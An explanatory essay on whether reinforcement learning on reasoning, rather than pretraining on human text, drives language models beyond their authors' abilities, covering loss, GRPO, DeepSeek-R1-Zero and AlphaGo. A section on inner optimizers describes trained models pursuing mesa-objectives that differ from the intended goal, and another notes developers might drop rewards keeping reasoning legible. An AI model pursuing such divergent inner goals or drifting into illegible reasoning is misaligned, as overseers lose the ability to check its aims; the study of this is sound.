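# Is reinforcement learning on reasoning now the main source of pressure toward superhuman inference?

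## What are the two kinds of training, and what would it mean for one to supply most of the pressure?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time. Developers train it in two broad stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict existing text, most of it written by people. During post-training, developers rework the pretrained model so that people can use it. Since OpenAI released its o1 models in September 2024, most of the attention to post-training has gone to reinforcement learning on reasoning (RL on reasoning). In this method, the model writes out its reasoning on a problem, a program checks the result, and the training procedure makes the reasoning that led to correct results more likely.

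In July 2025, models with this training from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad under competition-like conditions, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than a hundred independent experts. Several prominent researchers now credit RL with most of the recent progress, and some expect it to make models surpass the people who wrote their training text, but whether they are right depends a good deal on what they mean by these claims.

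### The training pipeline

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Pretraining compares those probabilities with the token that did come next, and the penalty for a poor prediction is the loss. If the model gave the actual token a probability *p*, then

loss = −log₂ *p*

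Giving the right token a probability of one half produces a loss of 1 bit, one eighth produces 3 bits, and certainty produces zero. The gradient lists, for each weight (an adjustable number inside the network), the rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. Training shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this on more text. For a leading model, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The result is a base model.

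A base model continues text, so when given an exam question it may answer it or write another question. Supervised fine-tuning corrects this using the same loss as pretraining and a much smaller set of expert-written demonstrations, each containing a question, the reasoning and the answer. Many developers also reward outputs that people prefer, using a second model trained to imitate human preferences. According to *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a handbook on post-training, fine-tuning on demonstrations teaches form, preference training teaches taste, and reinforcement learning with rewards computed by a program teaches judgment.

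The program in that last kind of training is called the verifier, and the number it outputs is the reward. *Lecture 5* of Lambert's course on post-training uses the example of summing all primes below 20. The model lists the primes, adds them one at a time and states an answer. The verifier extracts that answer and gives a reward of 1 if it equals 77. The text between question and answer is called the chain of thought, and one complete attempt is called a rollout. For programming tasks, the verifier runs the code against a set of tests.

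The notation in *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) shows how reinforcement learning differs from supervised fine-tuning. Let *x* be a question, *z* a piece of reasoning and *y* an answer. Supervised fine-tuning maximizes log π(*z*\*, *y*\* | *x*), the log-probability that the model π assigns to an expert's reasoning *z*\* and answer *y*\*. Reinforcement learning maximizes the expected reward *R*(*x*, *z*, *y*) over reasoning and answers that the model itself samples. With a simple verifier, *R* depends only on whether *y* is correct. The policy gradient, an update rule, then raises the probability of the tokens in successful rollouts. Reinforcement learning can therefore reward reasoning that nobody has written before, whereas fine-tuning trains the model to match existing text. With a simple verifier, any reasoning that reaches the right answer earns the reward, including good reasoning in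 an unfamiliar style and bad reasoning that gets there by luck.

The Chinese company DeepSeek ran an unusually pure form of this procedure. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes taking a base model, skipping supervised fine-tuning, and rewarding correct final answers, with an equal reward for placing the reasoning between set markers. The run lasted 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 rollouts per question, for a total of about 5.3 million rollouts. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But the resulting model, R1-Zero, was hard to read and mixed languages in its reasoning. To train R1, the company therefore began with a few thousand demonstrations, then alternated reinforcement learning with further fine-tuning and added rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. Most developers now mix stages and rewards in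 similar ways. Lambert himself calls the clean distinction between kinds of reward a teaching device that is rare in practice, and the same caution applies to separating training into two kinds.

### Superhuman inference

Superhuman inference means drawing conclusions that the people who wrote the training text could not have drawn. "Inference" has its older meaning here, rather than the engineering sense of running a finished model. Speed and price do not count, so a model does not qualify by reaching in a minute a conclusion that would have taken one of those people a week.

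A model can be better than the average author without being better than every author, and much of the published evidence concerns the average. DeepSeek compared R1-Zero's AIME scores with the mean score of human participants, which the model easily passed. Its accuracy reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common answer from repeated rollouts on each problem. But the people who set the contest could solve all of its problems. The Olympiad result meets a higher standard, though human contestants win gold medals every year.

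A model that had absorbed the skills of a good chemist, a good lawyer and a good topologist would outperform each of them on most questions. Some author could still match it on any single question, though, so it would not yet have made a superhuman inference by the definition above. This strict standard is hard to test, since nobody can list the conclusions that millions of authors could have drawn if they had tried. In practice, the closest thing to a test is a problem that able people have tried and failed to solve.

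### Three readings of the claim

Optimization pressure is the degree to which a training signal pushes a model's weights toward some ability. There is no direct way to measure it. The claim that RL on reasoning is now the main source of pressure toward superhuman inference may be about quantities, what the signals reward, or recent history.

The share claim is that RL takes most of the compute in training, or supplies most of the information from which the model learns. In 2016 the computer scientist Yann LeCun compared machine learning to a cake, with prediction as the cake, supervised learning as the icing and reinforcement learning as the cherry on top. Lambert repeats the comparison but adds that, for models that act as agents, RL may take a larger share of compute than the cherry suggests. Every token of pretraining text gives the model something to learn, whereas a pass-or-fail verdict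 on an RL rollout carries at most one bit, however long the rollout. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, estimates about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining and less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens for RL on long chains of thought. On figures like these, a developer could spend nine-tenths of its compute on RL while the model still got nearly all of its information from pretraining text.

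Ord warns against relying too heavily on the comparison, because his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn and some bits are more useful than others. Success or failure at a task is nearly always relevant to that task, while the exact wording of a hasty forum comment is relevant to very little. Testing the claim about RL's share would require compute budgets, the number and length of rollouts, and an agreed way of counting, and companies publish little of this. Lambert reports that for Olmo 3, an open model he helped build, generating rollouts took 5 to 14 times as much compute as updating the weights. RL's share would therefore be far smaller if generating rollouts were counted as running the model rather than training it.

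The ceiling claim is that only RL rewards a model for surpassing human authors, because predicting human text rewards skill only up to the human level. This claim doesn't depend on the amount of each kind of training. DeepSeek's researchers make a version of it, writing that models which learn from human reasoning are "inherently capped by the human-provided exemplars". They mean worked solutions that people write for post-training. Extending the point to pretraining on a large part of the internet requires a further argument, and some researchers reject the extension, arguing that predicting a text can demand more skill than writing it.

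The claim that useful human data is running out is sometimes mistaken for this one. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading figures in reinforcement learning, wrote that in mathematics, coding and science "the knowledge extracted from human data is rapidly approaching a limit" (quoted in Crouse 2025, *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*). A shortage of useful text would slow progress even if prediction rewarded superhuman skill without limit. Ord only expects models that learn from human text to improve more slowly near the top of the human range, where they can no longer copy the best techniques, and he does not say that they must stop there.

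Part of the ceiling claim can be assessed by argument alone, by asking what a perfect predictor of human text would have to know. Experiments can test the other part, what RL adds, but they need a measure that separates a new ability from a more reliable one. Researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* rollouts on a task succeeds; pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If a base model solves a certain problem in one rollout out of twenty, its pass@100 on that problem is already above 99%, because 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994. If RL then raises the success rate to nineteen in twenty, pass@1 goes from 5% to 95% and pass@100 hardly changes. Researchers call this sharpening, since RL has made an answer more likely that the model could already produce. Lambert lists it as an open question whether RL discovers new capabilities or elicits what pretraining had already taught. A clear case of discovery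 would show that RL had taken a model beyond its base model, but not that it had taken the model beyond the people who wrote its pretraining text, because a verifier that compares answers with a known key, as DeepSeek's did in mathematics, never requires a conclusion that is new to everyone.

The margin claim is that RL accounts for most of the recent gain in reasoning, even if pretraining supplied most of a model's total ability. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made this claim at the end of 2025, in a passage that Willison (2025) reproduces in *2025: The year in LLMs*. Karpathy wrote that RL against verifiable rewards offered so much capability per dollar that it consumed compute originally meant for pretraining, and that most of the year's progress came from models of about the same size with much longer RL runs.

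Run-time computation is a rival explanation for gains in reasoning. Reasoning models write long chains of thought when people use them, and longer chains raise scores even if the weights stay fixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names both post-training and extra run-time computation as growing sources of improvement, but does not divide the gains between them. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses benchmark data from OpenAI's models to estimate that a developer typically needs 10,000 times more RL compute to match the gain from 100 times more run-time computation.

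Testing the margin claim would mean comparing the same base model with and without RL at equal lengths of chain of thought. This comparison is hard to make fair because RL also teaches the model to use the extra length. R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer during training, though nothing instructed it to write more. Improvements in base models also complicate the result. According to Lambert's summary, several sources suggest that RL on reasoning became workable only with the base models of about 2024 onwards. If so, some of the gain that appears during RL is due to earlier improvements in pretraining, and an experiment on a single model can't show how much.

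The three claims need not all be true together. Suppose a laboratory spends most of its compute on RL and ends up with a model that reliably does what the base model managed one time in twenty. The share claim is true of its compute, and the margin claim may well be true too, but nothing here supports the ceiling claim. Now suppose a short RL run uses little compute but is the only part of training that ever rewarded a conclusion beyond the reach of any author. In that case the ceiling claim is true even though the share claim is false.

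### Inner optimizers

The source of the pressure also matters to an older debate in AI safety. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. Training is an optimizer in this sense because it searches through possible weights, and the criterion it selects by, such as the loss or the reward, is the base objective. The trained model may also be an optimizer. If so, it is called a mesa-optimizer, and the criterion that guides its search is the mesa-objective. Programmers write the base objective but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever training found that worked.

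In their example, an agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door in a maze, and every door in the training mazes is red. An agent that plans routes to doors and an agent that plans routes to red things will therefore collect the same rewards. In a new maze with blue doors and a few red objects that are not doors, the agent that plans routes to red things still navigates competently, but it goes to the wrong place.

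Thus, what training selects for does not determine what the trained model aims at, if it aims at anything. Scott Alexander makes a related point about language models in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. He observes that evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet a person doing a math problem thinks about math. Similarly, a model trained for prediction need not contain any thought about the next token.

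Some of the best-known worries about inner optimizers in language models concern pure predictors, which training never rewards for the effects of their outputs. If most of the pressure toward superhuman reasoning now comes from rewards for correct results, the arguments behind those worries assume the wrong base objective, and anyone who shares them has to ask what inner goals this kind of training would tend to produce.

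## How far can predicting human text push a model past the people who wrote it?

The ceiling claim assumes that a model could predict human text perfectly without having any ability that the text's writers lacked. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI alignment research, denies this in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), where "GPT" means any model trained on next-token prediction.

### Why prediction can be harder than writing

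Yudkowsky gives the example of a web page that lists triples of numbers: the product of two primes, then one of the primes, then the other. The page's author can multiply two primes on a computer in an instant. A model trained on the page sees the product first and has to predict the prime that follows, which it can only do well by factoring the product. For primes of 300 digits each, nobody knows a practical method, and a model without one has to spread its probability over so many candidates that its loss on that prime is close to a thousand bits. A model that could factor the product would have almost no loss. Yudkowsky doesn't expect any GPT to do this with large primes, but his example shows that a text can be harder to predict than it was to write, so a model with exactly the author's ability can still have loss left to remove.

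The task is hard because the product comes before the primes. If the primes came first, the model would only need to multiply. Tom Shlomi, in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay, points out that ordinary texts also tend to state an outcome before the events that produced it. In the extreme case, he argues, text that gave the outputs of logic circuits before their inputs would reward a predictor for solving any problem whose solutions are easy to check. He thinks the limits of training and model architectures will keep any real model from getting there, but he does not consider this a limit of the loss.

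Less artificial cases work the same way. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* takes an example from Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in which doctors write case histories of a new disease that none of them understands. One patient, a bat farmer, comes in with a cough and later has a fever. A model that has to predict "fever" for the next patient improves by learning how the disease progresses, which the doctors never worked out. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* uses games between copies of Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person. People put the games on the internet, but predicting the moves requires Stockfish's strength. A commenter there adds the results sections of scientific papers, since people who could predict the results would not have needed the experiment.

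Yudkowsky also argues that predicting text can take more than human skill even when the text comes entirely out of the author's head. People spend hours or days on an essay, while a model has to predict each token with a fixed amount of computation, which he put at perhaps 200 serial steps for GPT-4. Predicting which mistake someone will make also takes knowledge that the person lacks. He compares the predictor to an actress who plays you convincingly, including your errors, without being as error-prone as you are.

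He goes further at the end, calling it a "naked mathematical truth" that the training task is harder than being an actual human, and saying it would be surprising if GPTs came to think like humans in order to solve it.

### What the critics accept and what they dispute

Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, posted a reply the next day. He accepts that predicting the internet does not cap out at human intelligence, and says that in the limit the task has unlimited difficulty. But he rejects the comparison with being a human, because part of what a brain does is predict its own sensory input, and with unlimited resources that task is about as hard as predicting the internet. As an example, he describes a friend who analysed collider data for the discovery of the Higgs boson, which required a human brain to form a predictive model of the pooled results of a vast number of particle collisions.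 Astral Codex Ten draws a similar parallel with predictive coding, a neuroscience theory that the brain constantly predicts its next sense data and adjusts itself when it is wrong. Kulveit thinks humans and GPTs differ in what they predict and in the resources they have for it, and that these differences could push a GPT toward human ways of thinking or away from them.

Computational resources matter most for the question of pressure. A system with limited computation has to use it where it reduces error most, which Kulveit calls cognitive economy. If an author makes systematic errors, running the same faulty process often predicts them with the least computation, so the model comes to think like the author. If the errors are random, no reasonable amount of thought will predict them. Yudkowsky imagines a mind that hears someone make up nonsense words, perhaps reads their entire social media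 history, and gives 20% probability to the next nonsense word. Kulveit replies that even a very intelligent mind would not waste effort on this. He thinks the behavior a loss function would reward in principle is very weak evidence of what a system trained on it will learn.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, makes the same point with a game of rock-paper-scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which in some sense makes the game harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a player who ignores the encrypted message and picks at random still wins a third of the time, which takes no special intelligence. Christiano expects GPTs to become much smarter than humans in the limit, but he also expects AI to transform the world well before then. Until the limit, he thinks, it is an empirical question whether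 a model does its most useful thinking internally, to predict what a human would say, or by imitating the steps a human would write down. One could test this by asking a model to predict how a news story turns out, then asking it to predict what a person would write while thinking the story through step by step. If the imitated person forecasts better, some of the model's ability comes from copying human steps of reasoning. In 2023, Christiano thought each method did better in some respects.

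A later reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* says that Yudkowsky retreated in the comments to the weaker claim that human ability isn't enough for predicting human text. The reviewer accepts this claim but says the question no longer mattered much in practice by 2024, because developers had stopped relying on predicting human text alone.

Yudkowsky's essay closes by denying that GPTs are simulators. The term comes from the pseudonymous writer janus, who proposed in September 2022 that a GPT is a simulator rather than an agent with goals or a machine for answering questions. Astral Codex Ten explains that a GPT determines how a text unfolds from a given beginning, much as the laws of physics determine how events unfold from a given start. The speakers in the text are characters the model simulates, and they can be brilliant or foolish. In one of janus's examples, a user got a poor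 answer to a question, then got a good one by asking how a super-smart AI would answer it.

janus and Yudkowsky agree that a model that can simulate every author, and the events they describe, isn't limited to any one author's ability. In the simulator view, what a network could work out is also different from what its current character would write. If the prompt reads like a weak student's homework, the best prediction is a weak student's answer, even if the network could do much better. A pure predictor would therefore write a superhuman conclusion only in a context where one is likely to come next. A commenter on *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* suggests a prompt that announces an extensively verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. But any existing text that opens this way contains a wrong proof or is fiction, so a good predictor would continue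 with one of those.

Yudkowsky disagrees with janus about how the work divides inside the model. He doubts that a model consists of a powerful simulator plus a lesser part that decides whom to simulate, because working out exactly who is talking seems to him harder than simulating them.

### How strongly the loss pushes on rare hard tokens

The training loss weights every token equally. Ward A, another commenter on the forum copy, gives the example of a sentence that begins "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of". A person testing the model cares whether it knows the country, but predicting "capital" after "the" counts just as much in training. The pressure toward superhuman reasoning therefore depends on how many tokens need it and how much it could lower the loss on each.

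Assume that one token in 100,000 is predictable only by reasoning better than any author, and that such reasoning would save 10 nats on each. A nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits, and a saving of 10 nats means raising the probability of the right token from about 1 in 22,000 to near certainty. The average loss then falls by

10 nats × 1/100,000 = 0.0001 nats per token.

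A model could reduce its loss as much by raising its probability for the right token from 50% to 50.05% on one ordinary token in ten as by reasoning perfectly on the rare hard tokens. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) puts the loss of Kimi-K2-Base, the best base model in its comparison, at 0.638 bits per byte of text when the model sees 512 bytes of context. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) reports 4.79 characters per token for one model on web text. At that rate, Kimi-K2-Base's loss is roughly 2.1 nats per token, and perfect reasoning on the rare hard tokens would remove about 0.005% of it.

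Hard tokens are rare, but a whole training run still contains many of them. Meta pretrained its small model Llama 3.2 1B on up to 9 trillion tokens. If one in 100,000 were hard, that would include up to 90 million hard tokens, and each would produce a large gradient because the model had assigned the right token almost no probability. But the gradient from a factored number raises the probability of those particular digits, and memorizing them lowers the loss on that page as much as learning to factor would. The hard tokens also have little in common. Lists of factored numbers don't help a model learn about fevers, so the 90 million may amount to a modest number of examples for each of many unrelated skills, and the network has to fit all of these skills alongside everything that helps it predict ordinary text.

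Some of the loss would remain even for a perfect reasoner. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) writes the average loss as an exact sum:

loss = entropy of the next token given the context + avoidable error.

The entropy is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal predictor who has read the context and knows the true odds. If an author flips a coin and writes down the result, even the ideal predictor loses 1 bit. The paper divides this minimum loss into a part that more context would remove and a part that would remain however much the model read.

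Nobody knows how high the floor is for human text. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* extrapolates from published models to a floor of 0.593 bits per byte, about 0.044 below the loss of Kimi-K2-Base. If that is right, the saving on the hard tokens is about 1/1,500 of what a better model could still gain. That share depends heavily on how common hard tokens are assumed to be, and would be about 7% if they were one token in 1,000. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fits models of program code with two standard formulas for how loss falls with scale, and one implies a substantial floor while the other implies a floor near zero. The paper observes that most long stretches of text in a finite data set occur only once, so only one token ever follows them and nothing remains uncertain. A model can reach that zero by memorizing the data, so a low floor on this measure doesn't show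 that much reasoning is left to learn.

### A better answer than the author's

The avoidable error reaches zero only when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies with which authors write each continuation. Suppose that four in five people who work out 17 × 24 write the correct answer, 408, and one in five writes 398. A model that gives 80% to 408 and 20% to 398 has an average loss of 0.72 bits. A model that gives 99% to 408 and 1% to 398 has an average loss of 1.34 bits, so training pushes it back toward giving 398 a 20% chance. Matching the authors still takes skill, because the model has to identify both the right answer and the mistake people make. But on a question that every author gets wrong, any probability the model gives the right answer increases its loss.

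*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) shows a similar effect on a toy problem, in which a model has to say whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. A share *p* of the training examples include intermediate steps and the rest give only the answer. During pretraining, the model's accuracy suddenly jumps from about 50% to (*p* + 1)/2, as one would expect if the model had mastered the step-by-step method, used it in a share *p* of its attempts and guessed in the others. If a fifth of the examples include the steps, that is 60%.

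Pretraining therefore directly rewards superhuman inference only on tokens determined by something other than the author's judgment, such as an experiment, a chess engine or a multiplication. On other tokens, a smarter predictor does better by understanding the author better, and it is rewarded for predicting the author's conclusion. On the forum, the commenter titotal expected a model trained on human chess games to learn how people play and to lose to a program built to win. Experiments with such models can test this.

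Imitating text may also fail to teach some of the skill behind it. In dxu and habryka's *Goal oriented cognition in "a single forward pass"*, habryka argues that people learn from feedback over long stretches of thought, and so learn to avoid steps that would lead them into mistakes. A model that copies their writing has not learned which steps would lead the model itself into mistakes, and may keep making the same one. He still predicts that a model trained on human text would develop many vastly superhuman abilities, including memory for facts, next-token prediction and speed at writing code. Memory and speed are not forms of superhuman inference, but next-token prediction might be, depending on what a model has to infer to do it.

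### What base models infer from long texts

In 1951 the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated the entropy of English by asking people to guess the next letter of a text. Scheibner and colleagues ran a similar test on three published models and one they trained themselves, using tens of thousands of passages of web text. They measured the loss per character, or code length. With 100 characters of context, the models' results fell within the bounds Shannon had derived from his human participants. With more context, the loss kept falling out to about 10,000 characters with no sign of levelling off, except on poetry, where it seemed to level off.

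In *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026) tested four base models of 8 to 70 billion parameters on 500 historical books and 500 scientific documents, each up to about 131,000 tokens long. The models' prediction loss fell with each of twelve doublings of the context, though each reduction was roughly a fifth smaller than the one before.

Base models thus learn patterns that span thousands of words. These measurements don't establish that people would miss these patterns, since Shannon's human data cover only short contexts. We also can't tell from an average loss which inferences lowered it, since recalling a character's name from an earlier chapter and deducing the writer's native language both would.

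Scheibner and colleagues consider an explanation that would fit Yudkowsky's guess about working out who is talking. Each text may have a hidden property that stays constant throughout, which a model estimates more precisely the more it reads. They don't say what the property is, but the author's identity or background would be a natural candidate. They calculate that if this explains the results, the text must carry less than half a bit per character once the property is known. A direct test would give a base model and expert readers the same unsigned passages and compare how often each identified the author or the author's age and native language. The passages would have to be newer than the training data, because otherwise the model might have memorized them.

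The order in which models learn is some evidence about the pressure toward superhuman inference. Scheibner and colleagues tracked their own 1.7-billion-parameter model during training and found that its loss at short contexts soon came close to its final value, while its loss at long contexts improved much more slowly. We would expect this if training makes the common reductions in loss early and the small, scattered ones late.

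Some developers have tried to get more reasoning out of prediction by letting the model think before it predicts. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), the model writes a chain of thought before predicting the next token of ordinary text, and it earns a reward if the prediction matches. *RLP* (2025) rewards a chain of thought for how much it raises the log-probability of the actual next token, compared with a copy of the model that predicts without thinking. Both methods use reinforcement learning to remove the fixed limit on serial steps that Yudkowsky described. The target is still the author's next word, though. A model that reasoned its way to a better word would earn nothing under *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, and under *RLP* it would lose reward to the extent that its reasoning lowered the probability of the author's word.

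## How does rewarding correct answers train reasoning, and what limits it?

If every author gets a question wrong, training a model to predict their text makes it less likely to give the right answer. Rewarding correct answers can reverse this, but only if the model sometimes produces the right answer and the verifier accepts it.

### One training step

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is the main algorithm for this training, according to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026). DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), about a year before R1.

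The training program gives the current model the same problem several times. Sampling is random, so the attempts, called rollouts, differ. The verifier scores each rollout 1 or 0, and the program subtracts the group's average score from each score to get the rollout's advantage. The update raises the probability of every token in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for every token in rollouts with a negative advantage, in proportion to the size of the advantage. The slightly changed model then attempts the next problems.

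Suppose two of eight rollouts succeed. The average score is 0.25, so the advantages are

correct rollout: 1 − 0.25 = +0.75

wrong rollout: 0 − 0.25 = −0.25

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433, which gives each of the two correct rollouts an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the six wrong ones about −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero, so the step moves probability from the wrong rollouts to the correct ones. If only one rollout had succeeded, it would have received +2.65 and each of the seven failures −0.38, so rarer successes get a stronger push.

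If all eight rollouts fail or all eight succeed, every score equals the average, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. Bay and Yearick prove that the size of GRPO's update on a problem is proportional to the standard deviation of the group's scores. For a group of eight, the standard deviation is 0.5 with four successes, 0.43 with two, and 0.33 with one.

### Averaging over human text and over the model's own attempts

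Let π(token | context) be the probability that the model gives a token, and let ∇ stand for the gradient with respect to the weights. The two kinds of training then move the weights along

next-token prediction: average over human text of Σ ∇ log π(token | earlier tokens)

policy gradient: average over the model's own rollouts of *A* × Σ ∇ log π(token | problem, earlier tokens)

where *A* is the rollout's advantage and each sum runs over the tokens of one text. *DeepSeekMath* treats supervised training and reinforcement learning as one formula with two settings, where the text comes from and what number multiplies each token's gradient. For human text that number is always 1.

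The second formula can be derived with a little calculus. The expected reward is the sum, over every possible rollout, of the rollout's probability times its reward. Changing the weights changes the probabilities but not the rewards. Since the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, the gradient of the expected reward is the average, over rollouts sampled from the model, of the reward times the gradient of the rollout's log-probability. A handful of rollouts is enough to estimate it, and the verifier can be any program because the calculation uses only the reward it outputs. Subtracting a suitable constant from every reward makes the estimate less noisy without changing its average, since the probabilities always add up to 1.

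In the earlier multiplication example, training on prediction stops raising the model's probability of writing 408 once it reaches 80%, the share of authors who write it. Training with a verifier that accepts only 408 keeps raising that probability for as long as the model sometimes writes anything else.

The rollouts also change as the model does, unlike a fixed collection of human text. *DeepSeekMath* tested whether this matters by fine-tuning on correct solutions sampled either from the starting model or from the current one. The two methods did about equally well early in training, but sampling from the current model did much better later, when the model's attempts no longer resembled its initial ones.

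### Where resemblance to human reasoning still comes in

A simple verifier scores only the final answer, so a clear, textbook-style solution with an error in the last line gets 0, as does gibberish. Suppose a model correctly answers our question that no author can answer in one rollout out of a hundred. A group of 16 rollouts then has about a 15% chance of containing at least one success. If exactly one rollout succeeded, it would receive an advantage of about +3.87, and each failure about −0.26, even if no person had ever reasoned the way the successful rollout did.

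Human text still affects the process, because the model that generates the first rollouts was trained on it. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek also gave R1-Zero a small penalty for drifting from a reference copy of itself. DeepSeek updated that copy to the current model every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the drift but didn't keep R1-Zero close to the base model. Lambert reports that developers often drop this penalty for mathematics, though some have brought it back for long tasks that involve tools.

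Developers can also directly reward reasoning that resembles human reasoning. When DeepSeek trained R1, it added a reward for the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the intended language. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly less accurate. If other human-like features also reduced accuracy, a developer who wanted the strongest model would have a reason to stop rewarding them.

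### Go and chess

Board games gave the best early evidence that rewarding results can take a program past human ability. DeepMind first trained AlphaGo to predict moves in human games, then improved it with reinforcement learning through games against itself. In 2016, AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1. In the second game, it played a move that it estimated a human would choose about once in 10,000 times.

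AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned without human games. It began with random play, learned from the results of games against itself, and beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to 0. DeepMind also trained a similar network on expert human moves. That network predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero but played worse. AlphaZero later used the same method for chess, shogi and Go, and beat Stockfish, the chess program in the earlier example about predicting moves.

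Games have advantages over written reasoning for training. The rules decide the result of every finished game, so the verifier always works. The program plays against a copy of itself, which is about equally strong, so it gets a mix of wins and losses at every stage of training. AlphaZero searched through possible continuations before each move, and its network learned to choose moves as the search did. The network also learned to estimate the likely winner from any position, which gave it feedback long before the game ended.

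DeepSeek tried to use this kind of search on written reasoning by dividing answers into parts and training a second model to score them. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the peer-reviewed account of R1 in *Nature*, reports that the attempt failed to scale. A text can be continued in far more ways than a chess game, and a model that scores unfinished reasoning is hard to train. The search did help at run time when an already trained scoring model guided it, but repeated rounds of search and training did not keep improving the model.

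### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

R1-Zero is the closest well-documented language-model counterpart to AlphaGo Zero, because its training included no demonstrations of how to solve problems. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which began from random play, R1-Zero began from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model already pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

Published accounts give different scores for it on the 2024 AIME. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), which relies on DeepSeek's first report, gives 71.0%. The peer-reviewed figure is the 77.9% given earlier, which also appears in Nature Asia's press summary.

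According to *DeepSeek-R1*, R1-Zero's accuracy and response length both jumped at about step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum rollout length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. The later gains therefore depended partly on letting the model reason at greater length. R1-Zero also began to write "wait" much more often as it went back over earlier steps, though DeepSeek had never shown it examples of this during the run.

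The base model may have already seen such examples in pretraining. DeepSeek says that its pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, and therefore a lot of worked reasoning, and that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. As a check, the company ran about 10,000 steps of RL on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model released in August 2024, before OpenAI's first reasoning model. The resulting model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME and 18.1% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2-Math-7B. RL on reasoning can therefore work without text from earlier reasoning models, but the gain was much smaller than R1-Zero's.

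How much RL improves reasoning depends heavily on the base model. DeepSeek's early runs on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful improvement on the AIME, and the models repeated themselves as their responses grew longer. Models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters improved substantially with the same kind of training. Size may not be the only factor, since the smaller Qwen model also improved, and its specialized mathematical training may have made up for some of the difference. Lambert cites a similar finding from the Chinese company Xiaomi, that the share of mathematics and code in a model's earlier training limits what RL can achieve.

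Pure RL soon became less common. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), describes supervised fine-tuning followed by RL as the dominant recipe for reasoning models, because RL alone was slow and produced badly formatted text. DeepSeek, for example, had R1-Zero's correct solutions rewritten to read more naturally, then fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand of them. It reports that this model scored 59.0% on the AIME before any RL of its own. A stage of RL raised the score to 74.0%, and the finished R1 reached 79.8%.

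R1's reasoning then became training text for other models. A 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 800,000 samples generated with R1 scored 72.6% on the AIME, while a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained directly with RL scored 47.0%. The fine-tuned model learned by predicting tokens, but those tokens came from a model that had been rewarded for correct answers, which makes the two kinds of training harder to compare.

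Others quickly copied the method. Lambert lists Open-Reasoner-Zero, which repeated the experiment on a base model in February 2025 with public code and data. Lambert also lists a series of open models that moved from contest problems to long tasks with tools. In December 2025, DeepSeek's V3.2 used tools while reasoning.

### What the model can stumble on

Every rollout comes from the model, so RL can only reinforce reasoning that the model sometimes writes. *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice* (2025) calls this limit exploration stagnation. When a problem is too hard for the model, all the rollouts fail and the model learns nothing from it.

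If a model solves a problem with probability *p*, a group of *G* rollouts all get the same score with probability

*p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*

If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, all eight attempts in a group fail about 66% of the time, and the model learns nothing from them. If it solves the problem 1% of the time, this rises to 92%. Bay and Yearick applied this calculation to 215,608 mathematics problems that Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, had attempted 64 times each. On average, the model would learn nothing from a group of eight 44% of the time. Groups of 64 would reduce this only to 17%, partly because the model had never solved 4% of the problems and had always solved another 7%.

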